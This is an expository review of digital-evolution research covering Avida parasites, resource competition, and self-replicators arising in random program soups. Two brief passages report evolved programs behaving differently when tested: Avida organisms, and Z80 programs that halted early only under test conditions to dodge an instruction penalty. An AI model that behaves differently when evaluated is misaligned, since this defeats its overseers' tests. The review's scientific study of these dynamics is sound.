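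They then drew new initial values for every competition. The threshold rose in eight pairs, stayed about the same in two and fell in one, from 3.5 to 0.5. The remaining pair showed no clear pattern. For populations of 3,600, the average threshold was about 2.0 mutations per copy, compared with 1.4 in the original experiment. This is good evidence for the switch from fast to robust organisms, but one set of starting conditions isn't enough to establish an exact threshold. Comas and colleagues also doubted that the switch applies to RNA viruses, whose mutation rates are usually around or below one per copy.

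The effect also occurs outside Avida's language. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a population of self-copying neural networks in which fatal mutations became less common over time, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. This evidence is indirect because it shows robustness increasing but not a slow type displacing a fast one.

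*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, a 2011 paper, argues that robustness is a component of fitness, alongside speed of reproduction. On this view, natural selection still favours the fittest, though the name "survival of the flattest" can suggest otherwise. This fits the model, in which selection favours the type with the larger σ*Q* at every mutation rate.

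### What repeated runs add and what the rewards take away

Unlike Ray's single history of parasites and resistant hosts, the 50 runs with all nine rewards give an estimate of how often EQU evolves. With only 50 runs the estimate is rough, and the true figure could be from about a third to 60 percent. It also applies only to runs of that length, because some of the 27 populations that did not evolve EQU might have done so later.

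The controls also show more about causes than Ray's single comparison of communities with and without a parasite. Lenski and colleagues changed the rewards across hundreds of populations, then reversed individual mutations to see what each had contributed. Wilke, Wang and colleagues held the rewards constant and varied the mutation rate, so differences in the rewards cannot explain why the winners changed.

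The drawback of this control is that the experimenter decides which behaviour brings processor time. Computing EQU does not help an organism copy itself. It spread because Avida multiplied the merit of any organism that produced the right output. In Tierra, capturing a parasite's processor was useful even though no one had specified a reward for it.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, because complex features develop from simpler ones that were already useful. This is a good answer to the question they were asking, but it leaves open how often an environment nobody designed would offer such a convenient series of rewards.

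The size of the rewards also matters, and even the smallest doubles an organism's merit. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford, the latter a critic of mainstream evolutionary theory, found that no new logic functions evolved when mutations changed fitness by about 7.5 percent or less. The result shows that Avida's success with logic functions depends partly on how large the experimenter makes the rewards, but not that small advantages are useless in general.

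Rewards can also select for something the experimenter did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an Avida experiment in which organisms evolved to behave differently in tests than in the main population.

The standard set-up also removes most of the ways organisms could affect one another. They compete for space and processor time, but they cannot use each other's code, and a reward stays the same however many organisms collect it. Adami wrote in 2002 that there was "virtually no co-evolution in this system", which he considered an advantage because researchers could study adaptation to a fixed environment first. The absence of parasites and lasting specialists from these experiments is therefore not evidence that they can't evolve. Researchers had to add parasites to Avida to study them, and exhaustible rewards to study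 lasting specialists.

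## Avida experiments on scarce resources and parasites

Lenski and colleagues gave every Avida organism that computed EQU the same bonus, however many others computed it. Under such rules, a population ends up with one type of organism that performs most of the rewarded functions. Several types can coexist if each function is tied to a resource that organisms can use up, or if the experiment adds parasites that take processor time from their hosts.

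### Rewards that run out

Avida can link each logic function to its own pool of a resource, which is a number that the system tracks. Walker (2012) describes the rules in *The Evolution of Digital Communities Under Limited Resources*. At every update, a fixed amount flows into each pool and 1 percent of the pool's contents flows out. An organism that performs the function takes 0.25 percent of the pool, up to a maximum of one unit. If it takes an amount *A*, Avida multiplies the organism's merit, and therefore its share of processor time, by 2^*A*.

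These rules determine how much each organism gets. Let *F* be the inflow per update, *R* the contents of the pool, and *n* the number of times per update that organisms perform the function. The pool stops changing when

*F* = 0.01*R* + 0.0025*nR*

so each use yields

*A* = 0.0025*R* = *F*/(*n* + 4)

or one unit, if that is less. Once many organisms perform a function, doubling their number roughly halves what each of them takes.

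Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type does better when it is rare. *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow 2005) illustrates this with two types that reproduce equally fast when they make up 20 and 80 percent of a population. The first type reproduces more slowly than the second when its share is above 20 percent and faster when it is below, so its share tends to return toward 20 percent. If types instead do better when they are common, the same mixture is unstable, and a small gain by either type leads it to take over.

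### Why two specialists can coexist

Suppose a world holds 100 organisms of two types. Type A performs NOT and type B performs NAND, each once per update. Each update also adds 20 units of each resource. B takes slightly longer to copy itself, so with equal merit it reproduces 95 percent as fast as A.

| Number of A | Number of B | A's merit multiplied by | B's merit multiplied by | B's reproduction rate relative to A's |
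|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.16 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 55 | 45 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 90 | 2.00 | 1.16 | 0.55 |

B is the worse copier, but it spreads while it is rare because few organisms use its resource. The population settles at about 55 A and 45 B organisms. If the rewards were unlimited, they would double both types' merit in every row, and B would always reproduce at 95 percent of A's rate. If the two types started in equal numbers, A would outnumber B by about 170 to 1 after 100 generations.

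A generalist that performs both functions could upset this balance. In the mixture of 55 and 45, the second function would raise the first generalist's merit by 26 to 33 percent, so the generalist would spread unless the extra instructions lengthened its gestation time by more than that. With unlimited rewards, the second function would double its merit, so the generalist could spread despite a much larger increase in gestation time. Scarcity therefore favours specialists only when performing a function takes enough time. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar reason why generalists lose in Avida when resources are limited: organisms that consume all nine resources deplete every pool until specialists have the advantage.

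Cooper and Ofria studied this kind of coexistence in *Evolution of Stable Ecosystems in Populations of Digital Organisms* (2002). A mutating population always contains new mutants that will soon die out, which makes lasting types hard to count. The solution is to switch mutation off, let the organisms compete for a long time, and count the types that remain. According to Olson and colleagues, exactly one species survives when resources are unlimited. Walker summarises Cooper and Ofria's result as showing that stable communities of several types can evolve when resources are depletable.

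### How the number of species depends on supply

In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues measured how the number of species depends on the supply of resources. They supplied nine resources, one for each logic function, all at the same rate. They varied this rate between experiments from 0.1 to 100,000 units per update and ran 25 populations at each rate. Every population had 3,000 organisms, and each newborn replaced a randomly chosen one, so no type could survive by keeping to its own part of the grid. The ancestor could copy itself on a basic supply of processor time but performed no logic functions.

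Because Avida's organisms do not mate, the researchers defined species by ancestry rather than by interbreeding. They measured the distance between two organisms by counting the different genotypes on the lines leading back to their most recent common ancestor, then grouped organisms that were close together. They set the cutoff distance using runs with unlimited resources, which should each contain one species. Chow chose a cutoff that classified 75 percent of those runs correctly, so the method mistakenly finds a second species in about a quarter of them.

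The number of species was highest at intermediate inflows. It rose over time and then levelled off, and no run ended with more than six. Chow's thesis also gives the number of pairs of coexisting species at several inflow rates. A run with one species adds no pairs, a run with two adds one, and a run with six adds fifteen.

| Inflow of each resource, in units per update | Pairs of coexisting species |
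|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 10 | 111 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 4 |

The peak is therefore broad and flat, from about 10 to 1,000 units. The four pairs at either extreme are no more than counting error would produce if all 25 runs had one species each.

Diversity is low at both extremes of resource inflow, for different reasons. When inflow is very low, the reward for a logic function is too small to make up for the time spent performing it, and the dominant organisms live on the basic supply alone. When inflow is very high, the resources for the simplest functions can support the whole population. Chow and colleagues rewarded hard functions no more than easy ones, so a single species that performed easy functions and copied itself quickly took over.

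The researchers kept the population at 3,000 regardless of the inflow, so the inflow changed only what each function was worth. In nature, a richer environment often supports more organisms, which could affect the number of species in other ways.

They also examined one community of six species in detail. With mutation switched off, each species could invade a population of the other five when it started rare, and the numbers of all six soon settled. The successful invasions are direct evidence that rarity was an advantage. One species used a single resource, while another used five. Each species used more of at least one resource than any other species did.

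Specialists can also evolve from generalists and replace them. Chow started some runs with evolved organisms that used all nine resources, and these populations also split into several species, in one case six.

#### A steady number of species, but not the same species

Olson and colleagues repeated the design with 100 populations at an inflow of 10, ran each for a million updates, and found an average of 3.55 species. In further sets of 100 runs, they removed organisms at random halfway through, leaving between one and 500. Even populations reduced to one organism ended with about as many species as those left alone.

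The species in the rebuilt communities used resources differently from those before the disaster, but an undisturbed community changed at least as much in the same time. The supply of resources thus made the number of species fairly predictable, while the species themselves kept changing. Chow and colleagues had seen the same turnover when a new species occasionally displaced two old ones at once.

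#### Living on by-products

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied every resource from outside, but organisms can also create resources for one another. Chow and colleagues note that several types of the bacterium *E. coli* can evolve on a single sugar because some feed on substances that others release. Johnson and Wilke built a digital version of this in *Evolution of Resource Competition between Mutually Dependent Digital Organisms* (2004). Their world had two resources, and using either one produced the other as a by-product. Two types of organism evolved, each living on the other's waste, so neither could drive the other out without losing its own supply.

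### Scarcity and the hardest function

Walker asked whether scarce resources also affect how often complex functions evolve. She combined depletable resources with the graded rewards that Lenski and colleagues had used. Performing a function multiplied an organism's merit by 2^(*VA*), where *V* is the number of nands the function needs and *A* is 1 when its resource is plentiful and falls as the pool runs down. EQU, with *V* = 5, therefore multiplied merit by at most 32.

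EQU evolved in 167 of 200 populations when 100 units of each resource flowed in per update, compared with 67 of 200 when rewards were unlimited. Diversity was highest at an inflow of about 10, where 141 of 200 populations evolved EQU, so the higher success rate at 100 is hard to explain by diverse populations trying out more kinds of program alone.

Walker tested this explanation by measuring how often mutations produced EQU when EQU brought no reward. Whenever a mutation produced it, the system recorded the event and substituted another random mutation, so EQU could not spread. The median was 28.6 such mutations per 1,000 updates at an inflow of 100, 3.6 with unlimited rewards, and 2.9 at an inflow of 10. The most diverse populations produced EQU no more often than those with little diversity.

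One reason is that organisms at an inflow of 10 typically performed only two functions each, so they had fewer parts from which to build EQU than organisms at 100, which performed six. This cannot explain why unlimited rewards also did worse, because organisms there performed six functions too.

Walker's other explanation is that scarcity reduces the merit an organism loses when it exchanges one function for another. Most mutations that produced EQU in the earlier experiments destroyed some other function. Her populations went through about 0.28 generations per update. If all 3,600 organisms performed NOR once per generation, there would be about 1,000 uses per update, and at an inflow of 100 each use would yield a tenth of a unit. NOR would then multiply merit by only 1.32, compared with 16 under unlimited rewards. An organism that lost NOR and gained EQU would end up with about 24 times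 its former merit if EQU's resource was still unused. With unlimited rewards, the same exchange would only double its merit. Walker reports strong causal evidence that the smaller losses in these exchanges contributed to the evolution of EQU.

The estimate also suggests that scarcity ends at an inflow of about 1,000, where every organism in this example could take nearly a full unit. Walker found that resources were effectively unlimited from about that level. Chow and colleagues still found many species at that inflow, probably because their organisms could collect the same reward repeatedly. One common organism in their experiments performed each of three functions about 96 times in its life, so its population would have drained the pools much faster.

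Walker also had whole communities compete with each other, and repeated contests gave consistent outcomes. Among communities whose members had evolved together, the more diverse ones tended to win, and those made up of generalists tended to lose. Among communities she had assembled at random, generalists were an advantage. How well a type of organism does may therefore depend on whether it has evolved alongside its neighbours. Still, the community properties she measured explained at most 35 percent of the variation in success.

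### How a parasite infects a host in Avida

Avida organisms cannot run one another's code, so Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011), in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, had to build parasites into the system. Their parasite is a self-copying program that runs inside a host as a second thread, with its own instruction pointer. It reproduces in four steps:

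1. The parasite copies its code, using processor time taken from its host.
2. It executes an instruction called inject, and Avida picks a random cell of the grid as the target.
3. The infection succeeds if the cell contains an uninfected organism that performs at least one of the logic functions the parasite performs.
4. The new parasite begins to run there and takes a share of that host's processor time.

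The experimenters set the share of a host's processor time that the parasite takes, which they called virulence. At 0.5, host and parasite divide the time equally, and their numbers settle at a steady level. At 1, the parasite takes all the time and the host can no longer reproduce. The two populations then rise and fall in turn, as hosts and parasites did in Tierra. The main experiments used 0.8, which leaves a host one fifth of its processor time. The host then needs about five times as long to produce an offspring, and another organism's offspring may replace it before it finishes.

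Each function a host performed made it vulnerable to parasites that performed the same one, but a host that performed none could not reproduce. To reproduce, it had to consume some of the world's one resource, which it could do only by performing at least one of nine logic functions, all of which brought in the same amount. Zaman and colleagues compare these functions with the receptors through which bacteria take in food and to which viruses attach. A host that performed only NOT could escape a parasite that performed only NOT by replacing that function with another. The parasite's descendants could then catch up by evolving the new function.

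The researchers also withheld the instructions for creating threads. An organism could hold only two threads, so a host could otherwise have kept parasites out simply by starting a second thread of its own.

### Parasites and the diversity of hosts

Zaman and colleagues compared 50 populations with parasites to 50 without, for 200,000 updates each. They sorted hosts into types by which functions they performed and calculated the Shannon index,

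*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of hosts that belong to type *i*. The index is zero if all hosts are alike. It rises when there are more types or when their numbers are more equal. With *k* equally common types, it is ln *k*.

Parasites raised the index by 1.78 (95 percent confidence interval 1.51 to 2.06), equivalent to multiplying the number of equally common types by about six. Because mutation constantly produces new types, the researchers also ran populations in which they stopped all mutations after 100,000 updates. Parasites still raised the index by 1.15, equivalent to about three times as many types, so they were helping existing types persist as well as promoting new ones.

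The analysis left out the 9 of 50 communities that had lost their parasites. If their hosts were less diverse, excluding those communities would exaggerate the effect somewhat, though it's unlikely to account for a difference of this size.

The likely mechanism is again an advantage of being rare. Parasites that can infect the most common type of host find the most victims, which limits that type and lets others spread. But Zaman and colleagues noted that resistance may also slow a host's reproduction, so that resistant hosts do better when parasites are common and worse when parasites are scarce. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

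Chow and colleagues ran Avida with several resources and no parasites, while Zaman and colleagues ran it with parasites and one resource. In *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, Acosta and Zaman (2022) studied the effects of resources and parasites together and concluded that they interact.

### Parasites and the complexity of hosts

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used the same kind of parasite in longer runs of 500,000 updates. They measured a host's complexity by the number of nands needed for the hardest function it performed. All functions brought the same benefit, so performing a harder one gave hosts no direct advantage. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Lenski and colleagues had needed a series of increasing rewards to get EQU, whereas here parasites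 had a similar effect without such a series.

A hard function gives a host no general protection in Avida, because a parasite needs to share only one function with its host, hard or easy. Their coevolution therefore need not be an arms race, in which each side's improvement forces the other to improve. Hosts could in principle have switched back and forth between NOT and NAND forever, and their first new function was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT.

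Zaman and colleagues explain the rise by what they call the parasites' memory. Most hosts performed a single function, but parasites often came to perform four or five, so they could infect several types of host, including types that were no longer common. A host that returned to an old function was therefore still vulnerable. The functions that few parasites performed were increasingly the hard ones. In a dissertation, Zaman (2014) also found that the networks of which parasites infected which hosts were more nested than a neutral model predicts, meaning that parasites with few types of host tended to infect types that parasites with many also infected.

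The researchers tested the explanation by changing what the hosts faced:

| What the hosts faced | Complexity that evolved |
|---|---|
| No parasites | low |
| Parasites that evolved along with them | high |
| The same, but with all parasites removed halfway through | in between |
| A fixed mixture of parasites, saved from the middle of an earlier run | in between |
| Parasites that changed as they had in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | in between |
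| Single parasites and single hosts, in alternating rounds of resistance and infection | about as low as without parasites |

The last row shows the most direct test. In each round, the researchers kept only one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host. This left no population in which broad parasites had an advantage, and complexity stayed low even after 50 rounds. The old champions in *Digital Red Queen* had a comparable effect, but the experimenters preserved those, while in Avida selection preserved the parasites' ability to infect old types of host.

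The replayed parasites in the fifth row are weaker evidence, because 30 of the host populations drove them to extinction. Without parasites, hosts are no longer selected for greater complexity, which could explain part of the shortfall in host complexity. Extinction is much less of a problem for the fixed mixtures, which died out in only 3 of 49 runs and still produced less complex hosts than evolving parasites did.

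The researchers also started some runs with hosts and parasites that could already perform EQU. Hosts quickly escaped the parasites by switching to simpler functions, and average complexity fell. It then levelled off at about the same height as in the runs that started with NOT. This was well above the level without parasites, so parasites evidently maintained complexity as well as increasing it.

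This result probably depends on the list of functions. Avida offers nine, and only two of them need a single nand. Once parasites match the easy functions, hosts can escape only by switching to harder ones. If there were hundreds of easy functions, hosts could keep switching among them without becoming more complex. "Complexity" here also refers to a single function, not the whole program.

Parasites also affected how easily mutations could change the hosts' functions. The researchers tried every possible single-instruction change in the most common host from each population. Changes that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. This difference is not easily explained by which functions the hosts performed, because it remained when the researchers compared hosts with exactly the same functions, although such changes were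 rarer in both groups. Such code gives a host no immediate benefit, but its descendants can escape a parasite with a single mutation, so its lineage is more likely to survive.

### Avida's parasites and Tierra's

Ray's one comparison in Tierra was consistent with the diversity experiment, but his longer hosts might only have been dying out more slowly. That explanation is harder to apply to Avida, because Zaman and colleagues let their populations compete for about 1,000 generations after mutation stopped, roughly ten times as long as Ray's test, and saw the difference across dozens of runs. Their result makes Ray's interpretation more plausible, but it cannot show that his hosts would have lasted.

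The two kinds of parasite harm their hosts in different ways. Ray (1996), in *Ecological Evolution*, named processor time and code as two valuable things that Tierra's organisms evolved to exploit in one another. Tierra's first parasites used only the host's code, whereas Avida's parasites bring their own copying code and take the host's processor time. In that respect they are closer to Tierra's hyper-parasites.

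Parasites evolved in Tierra because its organisms could read and execute each other's code. In Avida, researchers wrote the first parasite, gave it an instruction for infecting hosts, and decided how much processor time it would take. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* notes that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living organisms. The Avida experiments therefore provide strong evidence about how parasites affect a population once present, but only Tierra shows parasites evolving from free-living organisms.

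## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and most Avida experiments also begin with a hand-written program. Experiments that start this way don't show whether competition for processor time could begin without a programmer to supply the first self-copying program, or replicator. To find out, some researchers generated random Avida programs and tested whether each could copy itself. Others filled a soup with random code, let the programs run on one another, and waited to see whether a replicator would spread.

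### How rare replicators are in Avida

One of Avida's standard ancestors has 15 instructions, each chosen from a set of 26. In *From Entropy to Information*, Adami and LaBar (2015) estimated that a thousand processors, each testing a million random programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find that exact program. But when they tested a billion random programs of the same length, 58 could copy themselves.

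The estimate is misleading because many different programs can copy themselves, and most instructions in a typical replicator could be something else. If *N*ₑ of the *N* possible programs of a given length are replicators, the information needed for copying, measured in instructions, is

*I* = −log₂₆(*N*ₑ/*N*)

and the chance that a random program is a replicator is 26^(−*I*). For the 15-instruction programs, *I* is about 5.1, so finding a replicator is about as hard as guessing five instructions correctly, not fifteen.

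*Origin of life in a digital microcosm* later searched every possible program of seven or eight instructions, and *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world* (C G and Adami, 2021) searched every program of nine. The last three rows of the table come from Adami and LaBar's random samples.

| Program length | Programs tested | Replicators found | Frequency |
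|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all 8 billion | 0 | none |
| 8 | all 209 billion | 914 | 1 in 228 million |
| 9 | all 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 1 in 150 million |
| 15 | 1 billion | 58 | 1 in 17 million |
| 30 | 1 billion | 106 | 1 in 9 million |
| 100 | 300 million | 17 | 1 in 18 million |

Replicators become more common as program length increases up to 30 instructions, because longer programs have more places for the code needed for copying. Adami and LaBar suspected that the trend then reverses because a very long program is more likely to contain an instruction that prevents copying.

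These frequencies depend heavily on Avida's language. The 914 shortest replicators all contain the same three instructions, which Avida's designers provided to reserve memory, copy one instruction, and split off the offspring. Adami and LaBar point out that replicators would be very easy to find if a single instruction meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in".

### Which replicators could evolve

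LaBar and colleagues evolved ten populations from each of 170 random replicators. After 1,000 generations, about 97 percent of the replicators had at least doubled their rate of reproduction. When the researchers rewarded logic functions, all 58 of the 15-instruction replicators evolved at least one function in at least one population. The hand-written ancestor did so in only one of its ten populations, the worst result of all. Evolution in Avida therefore does not depend on a cleverly designed ancestor.

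The way a replicator copied itself largely determined how it evolved. The experiments in *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* fixed program length at 15 instructions, and 75 of the billion random programs could reproduce. Of these, 22 made exact copies. The other 53 miscopied themselves in a regular way, but their descendants eventually included exact copiers.

An Avida program copies itself by reading at one marker and writing at another, and the two markers have to be 15 cells apart before copying starts. Sixty-two of the replicators moved the write marker directly into position. Twelve moved both markers forward by running the copying loop about 15 times, then sent the read marker back to the beginning. One program combined the two methods. If the loop has *L* instructions, the second method executes about 15*L* more instructions than the first. With a three-instruction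 loop that copies one instruction per pass, a program executes 57 instructions to reproduce by the first method and 102 by the second.

The direct copiers became the fastest, but the roundabout copiers were better at evolving logic functions. Seven of the 12 roundabout copiers evolved a function in every population, compared with one of the 62 direct copiers. The researchers suggested that this happened because mutations that speed up copying occupy positions that logic code would need. To test this, they first selected all the replicators for speed alone, then rewarded logic functions. The number of direct copiers that evolved any function fell from 26 to 7, while the roundabout copiers did about as well as before.

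This trade-off depends on program length being fixed. In the experiments with the 914 shortest replicators, programs could grow, and the roundabout copiers gained more speed and were the only ones to evolve logic functions. The researchers also put ten copies of each of the 914 into one population and repeated this 200 times. In 131 of the runs, the most common program at the end descended from one of the three replicators that were fastest at the start. So if replicators arise often, the fastest will probably displace the rest, but if only one arises, what evolves later depends on which one it is.

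### A soup in which programs overwrite each other

The Avida searches tested each program separately, in its own memory. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) put random programs together in a "soup" without testing or rewarding them. The soup usually held 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. The main language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and nearly all the others do nothing. The instructions move two markers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one marker to the other, and form loops.

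Each interaction takes four steps:

1. The system draws two programs at random, A and B, and joins them into one stretch of 128 bytes.
2. It runs this stretch from the first byte of A, for at most 8,192 steps.
3. The running code may change any of the 128 bytes, including its own.
4. The system cuts the stretch in the middle and returns the halves to the soup in place of A and B.

If A contains a loop that copies A into the second half, it overwrites B, and two copies of A return to the population. The population size is fixed, so each new copy replaces another program. Every program is equally likely to be drawn, so a replicator's share of processor time grows with its numbers, as it does in Tierra when every program gets an equal time slice.

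Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the soup. A file of random bytes hardly compresses, whereas a soup full of copies compresses very well. By this measure, replicators took over 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. The researchers compared these runs with three other sets of 1,000:

| Start of the run | Epochs | Runs taken over |
|---|---|---|
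| Random programs | 16,000 | 40 percent |
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3 percent |
| Random programs and one hand-written replicator | 128 | 22 percent |
| Random programs, with no mutation and a fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 | about 50 percent |

The runs with the hand-written replicator show that 128 epochs are enough for a takeover. Since takeovers almost never happened in the short runs without it, replicators present at the start cannot explain most of the takeovers in the long runs. The 22 percent figure also shows how easily a lone replicator is lost. Half the time it is second in its pair, and the first program's code may destroy it. The last row shows that takeovers do not require mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

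### Does interaction find replicators, or only spread them?

Two members of the team later revised that conclusion with three colleagues. As Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) explain in *BFF*, compression shows when a replicator has taken over, not when one first appears. They therefore built a detector that tests programs individually. It runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to new random bytes, and so on for five generations. It does this nine times and counts the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes stay consistent.

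They then counted how many programs each method went through, on average, before it produced a replicator:

| Method | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs running on each other | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two markers exactly one program length apart, so the copy lands in the right position. These figures come mainly from a version of BFF with a single copying instruction, so they don't predict how long the 2024 runs should have taken. Knierim and colleagues saw very similar results in other versions, though.

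Interaction was about six times as fast as blind sampling, but sampling from a better mixture of bytes was much faster still. Adami and LaBar had found the same effect with ordinary text. A billion random seven-letter strings have only about a one in eight chance of including the word "origins", but when they drew letters at the frequencies found in English, the word appeared twice. But choosing a good mixture requires some knowledge of the language. With all byte values equally likely, gradual mutation needed hundreds of millions of programs to find a replicator.

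Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a replicator that never meets another program has nowhere to put its copies. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far programs could combine copied pieces. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they did not take over. The 2024 success rates therefore measure how often replicators took over, but they are not evidence that interaction is an unusually good way of finding replicators. Random search had worked in other languages too. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Koza used it to find self-copying programs in Lisp.

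The choice of programming language can make takeovers nearly certain or prevent them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator they could write had 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no replicator arose in either version after billions of executions. When they added a hand-written replicator, its copies often took over the soup, so a system can sustain replicators even if it is very unlikely to produce one.

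### Programs that must copy themselves and solve a problem

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) rewarded random programs for calculating polynomials as well as copying themselves. They spread 524,288 programs of 32 bytes across 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial. The programs ran on a software emulation of the Z80 microprocessor.

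In every epoch, the system first runs each program alone on three inputs, for at most 512 instructions per input. A program that gets all three answers right interacts with certainty, less a penalty for the instructions it used, and any other program interacts with probability 0.3. For a successful program that used *k* instructions on average, the probability is

*p* = 1 − *C* · *k*/512

where *C* sets the size of the penalty and is normally 0.3. A correct program that uses all 512 instructions interacts with probability 0.7, and one that uses 50 with probability 0.97. In an interaction, the system joins two programs and runs them much as in BFF.

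A correct answer gives a program only more chances to interact, whereas in Avida it would give the program extra processor time. A program that solves its polynomial but cannot copy itself produces no offspring from those chances, and a replicator eventually overwrites it.

Replicators arose from the random bytes, and the same programs came to solve polynomials too. In averages over 100 runs, the first successful replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time, using a chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As these replicators spread, the number of solved polynomials fell because they had no room for other code. Replicators that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory, then replaced them. These needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved polynomials rose again.

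The LDIR replicators also tolerated mutations better, and they took over even when the polynomials made no difference to a program's chances, though the polynomials sped up the takeover. The polynomials mattered more when the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language. Programs then evolved a loop around a simpler copying instruction, but without the polynomials this loop had not fully taken over after 10 million epochs.

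#### Stopping early

The researchers did 100 runs at each of eight penalty values. Higher penalties led to programs that used fewer instructions in the test, mostly because they executed HALT as soon as they had the answer. But a program that always halts early may stop before it has copied itself.

A minority of populations evolved a way around the penalty. One of the processor's registers holds the input during the test, and 15 of the 16 possible inputs are nonzero. During an interaction, the register always holds zero. Some programs halted only if this register was not zero, so they executed fewer instructions in the test and still copied themselves afterwards. Like the Avida organisms that behaved differently when tested, they had evolved to respond to a difference that the experimenters had not meant as a signal. The penalty applied only to the test, so these runs do not show how programs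 would evolve if it also applied to copying.

#### What copying from scratch costs

Solutions to harder polynomials usually developed from solutions to easier ones. When 5 percent of interactions paired a program with one drawn from the whole population, partial solutions could spread from one grid to another. Without such pairings, the grids solved only first-degree polynomials.

In a control experiment, Cicala and colleagues had the system copy programs automatically. The populations in this experiment solved more of the hard polynomials, because their programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and were copied exactly. Populations that had to evolve a copying method reached solutions by more varied routes, but their programs were not better at solving problems.

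### Paying for every instruction

*Tapes Together Strong*, by Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), makes copying compete directly with everything else a program does. Its 16,384 random Z80 programs each receive 24 units of energy per epoch and can store up to 255. Every instruction costs one unit. When two programs meet, both run at the same time in their joined memory, and energy determines whose instruction comes next. A program with energy *E*₁ gets the next turn with probability

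*E*₁/(*E*₁ + *E*₂)

so one with 60 units gets three turns for every turn of a partner with 20.

Jha and colleagues added an instruction, STEAL, that takes energy from the partner but loses a fifth of it on the way. They estimate that an efficient replicator spends 11 units to copy itself. If a theft takes 8 units, a program's energy changes as follows in one encounter:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
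|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | +5 |
| Program steals | +19.4 | +11.4 |

Stealing gives a program 6.4 more units of energy whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in standard models with random partners and no memory of past encounters, programs that steal usually outcompete those that don't.

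In these soups, replicators evolved and stealing stayed low, even when programs were paired at random. Jha and colleagues explain that thieves drain the energy needed for copying, while programs that do not steal build up reserves, which give them more turns. In one recorded encounter, such a program overwrote a thief before it had finished.

Thieves were still common in some conditions. They averaged about 20 percent of the population across 240 runs, ten for each combination of six theft sizes and four levels of efficiency. Their share was 7.5 percent when a theft took 24 units but 30 percent when it took 64, which is hard to explain if larger thefts simply starve the thief. In a separate test without mutation, thieves did become rarer when the theft rose from 16 to 32 units. Jha and colleagues argue that wasted energy and copying methods that can evolve together limit stealing.

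A simpler model supports part of this argument. Thieves took over when the energy programs had after an encounter determined which one copied itself, but programs that did not steal took over when the energy they had beforehand determined it. The outcome therefore depends on when the allocation rule converts energy into a chance to reproduce.

Jha and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean not stealing energy, which can also mislead. They acknowledge that programs that do not steal still reproduce by overwriting their partners. The energy that such a program leaves with its partner can then power its own copy, so not stealing may benefit its offspring more than its partner.

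The even supply of energy also mattered. When some places received much more energy than others, populations whose members met random partners ended up with simple programs and little energy, while those whose members met only their neighbours kept more energy and evolved more complex code. In another experiment, programs had to do sums to get most of their energy, and they solved more when they received less energy automatically.

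### Why ordinary software is different

The experiments show that competition can begin without a hand-written ancestor. This is likely when the language allows a short replicator, the system runs whatever code it contains, running code can write where other code will later run, and the system tries millions of programs. No replicator arose in SUBLEQ, which met the other conditions but has no short replicator.

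The soups tolerate random code far better than the brittle languages Ray complained of. BFF ignores unknown bytes, and when a random Z80 program tries to write outside the joined memory, the emulator redirects the write to a cell inside it. An ordinary operating system would normally stop such a program. It also gives each program its own memory, so code that copies itself into the next 32 bytes would not reach another program. Jha and colleagues list their assumption of unrestricted access to a partner's memory as a limitation. A soup also keeps drawing every program to run, whereas a copy in an ordinary file does nothing until something starts it.

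Each additional byte that must have one particular value makes a self-copying program 256 times less likely to arise by chance. If all 25 bytes of the SUBLEQ variant's replicator had to be exact, the chance of 25 random bytes matching it would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. The real chance of getting a replicator is higher because other programs could also copy themselves, but nobody knows how much higher. A success rate measured in BFF therefore cannot be converted into one for another system.

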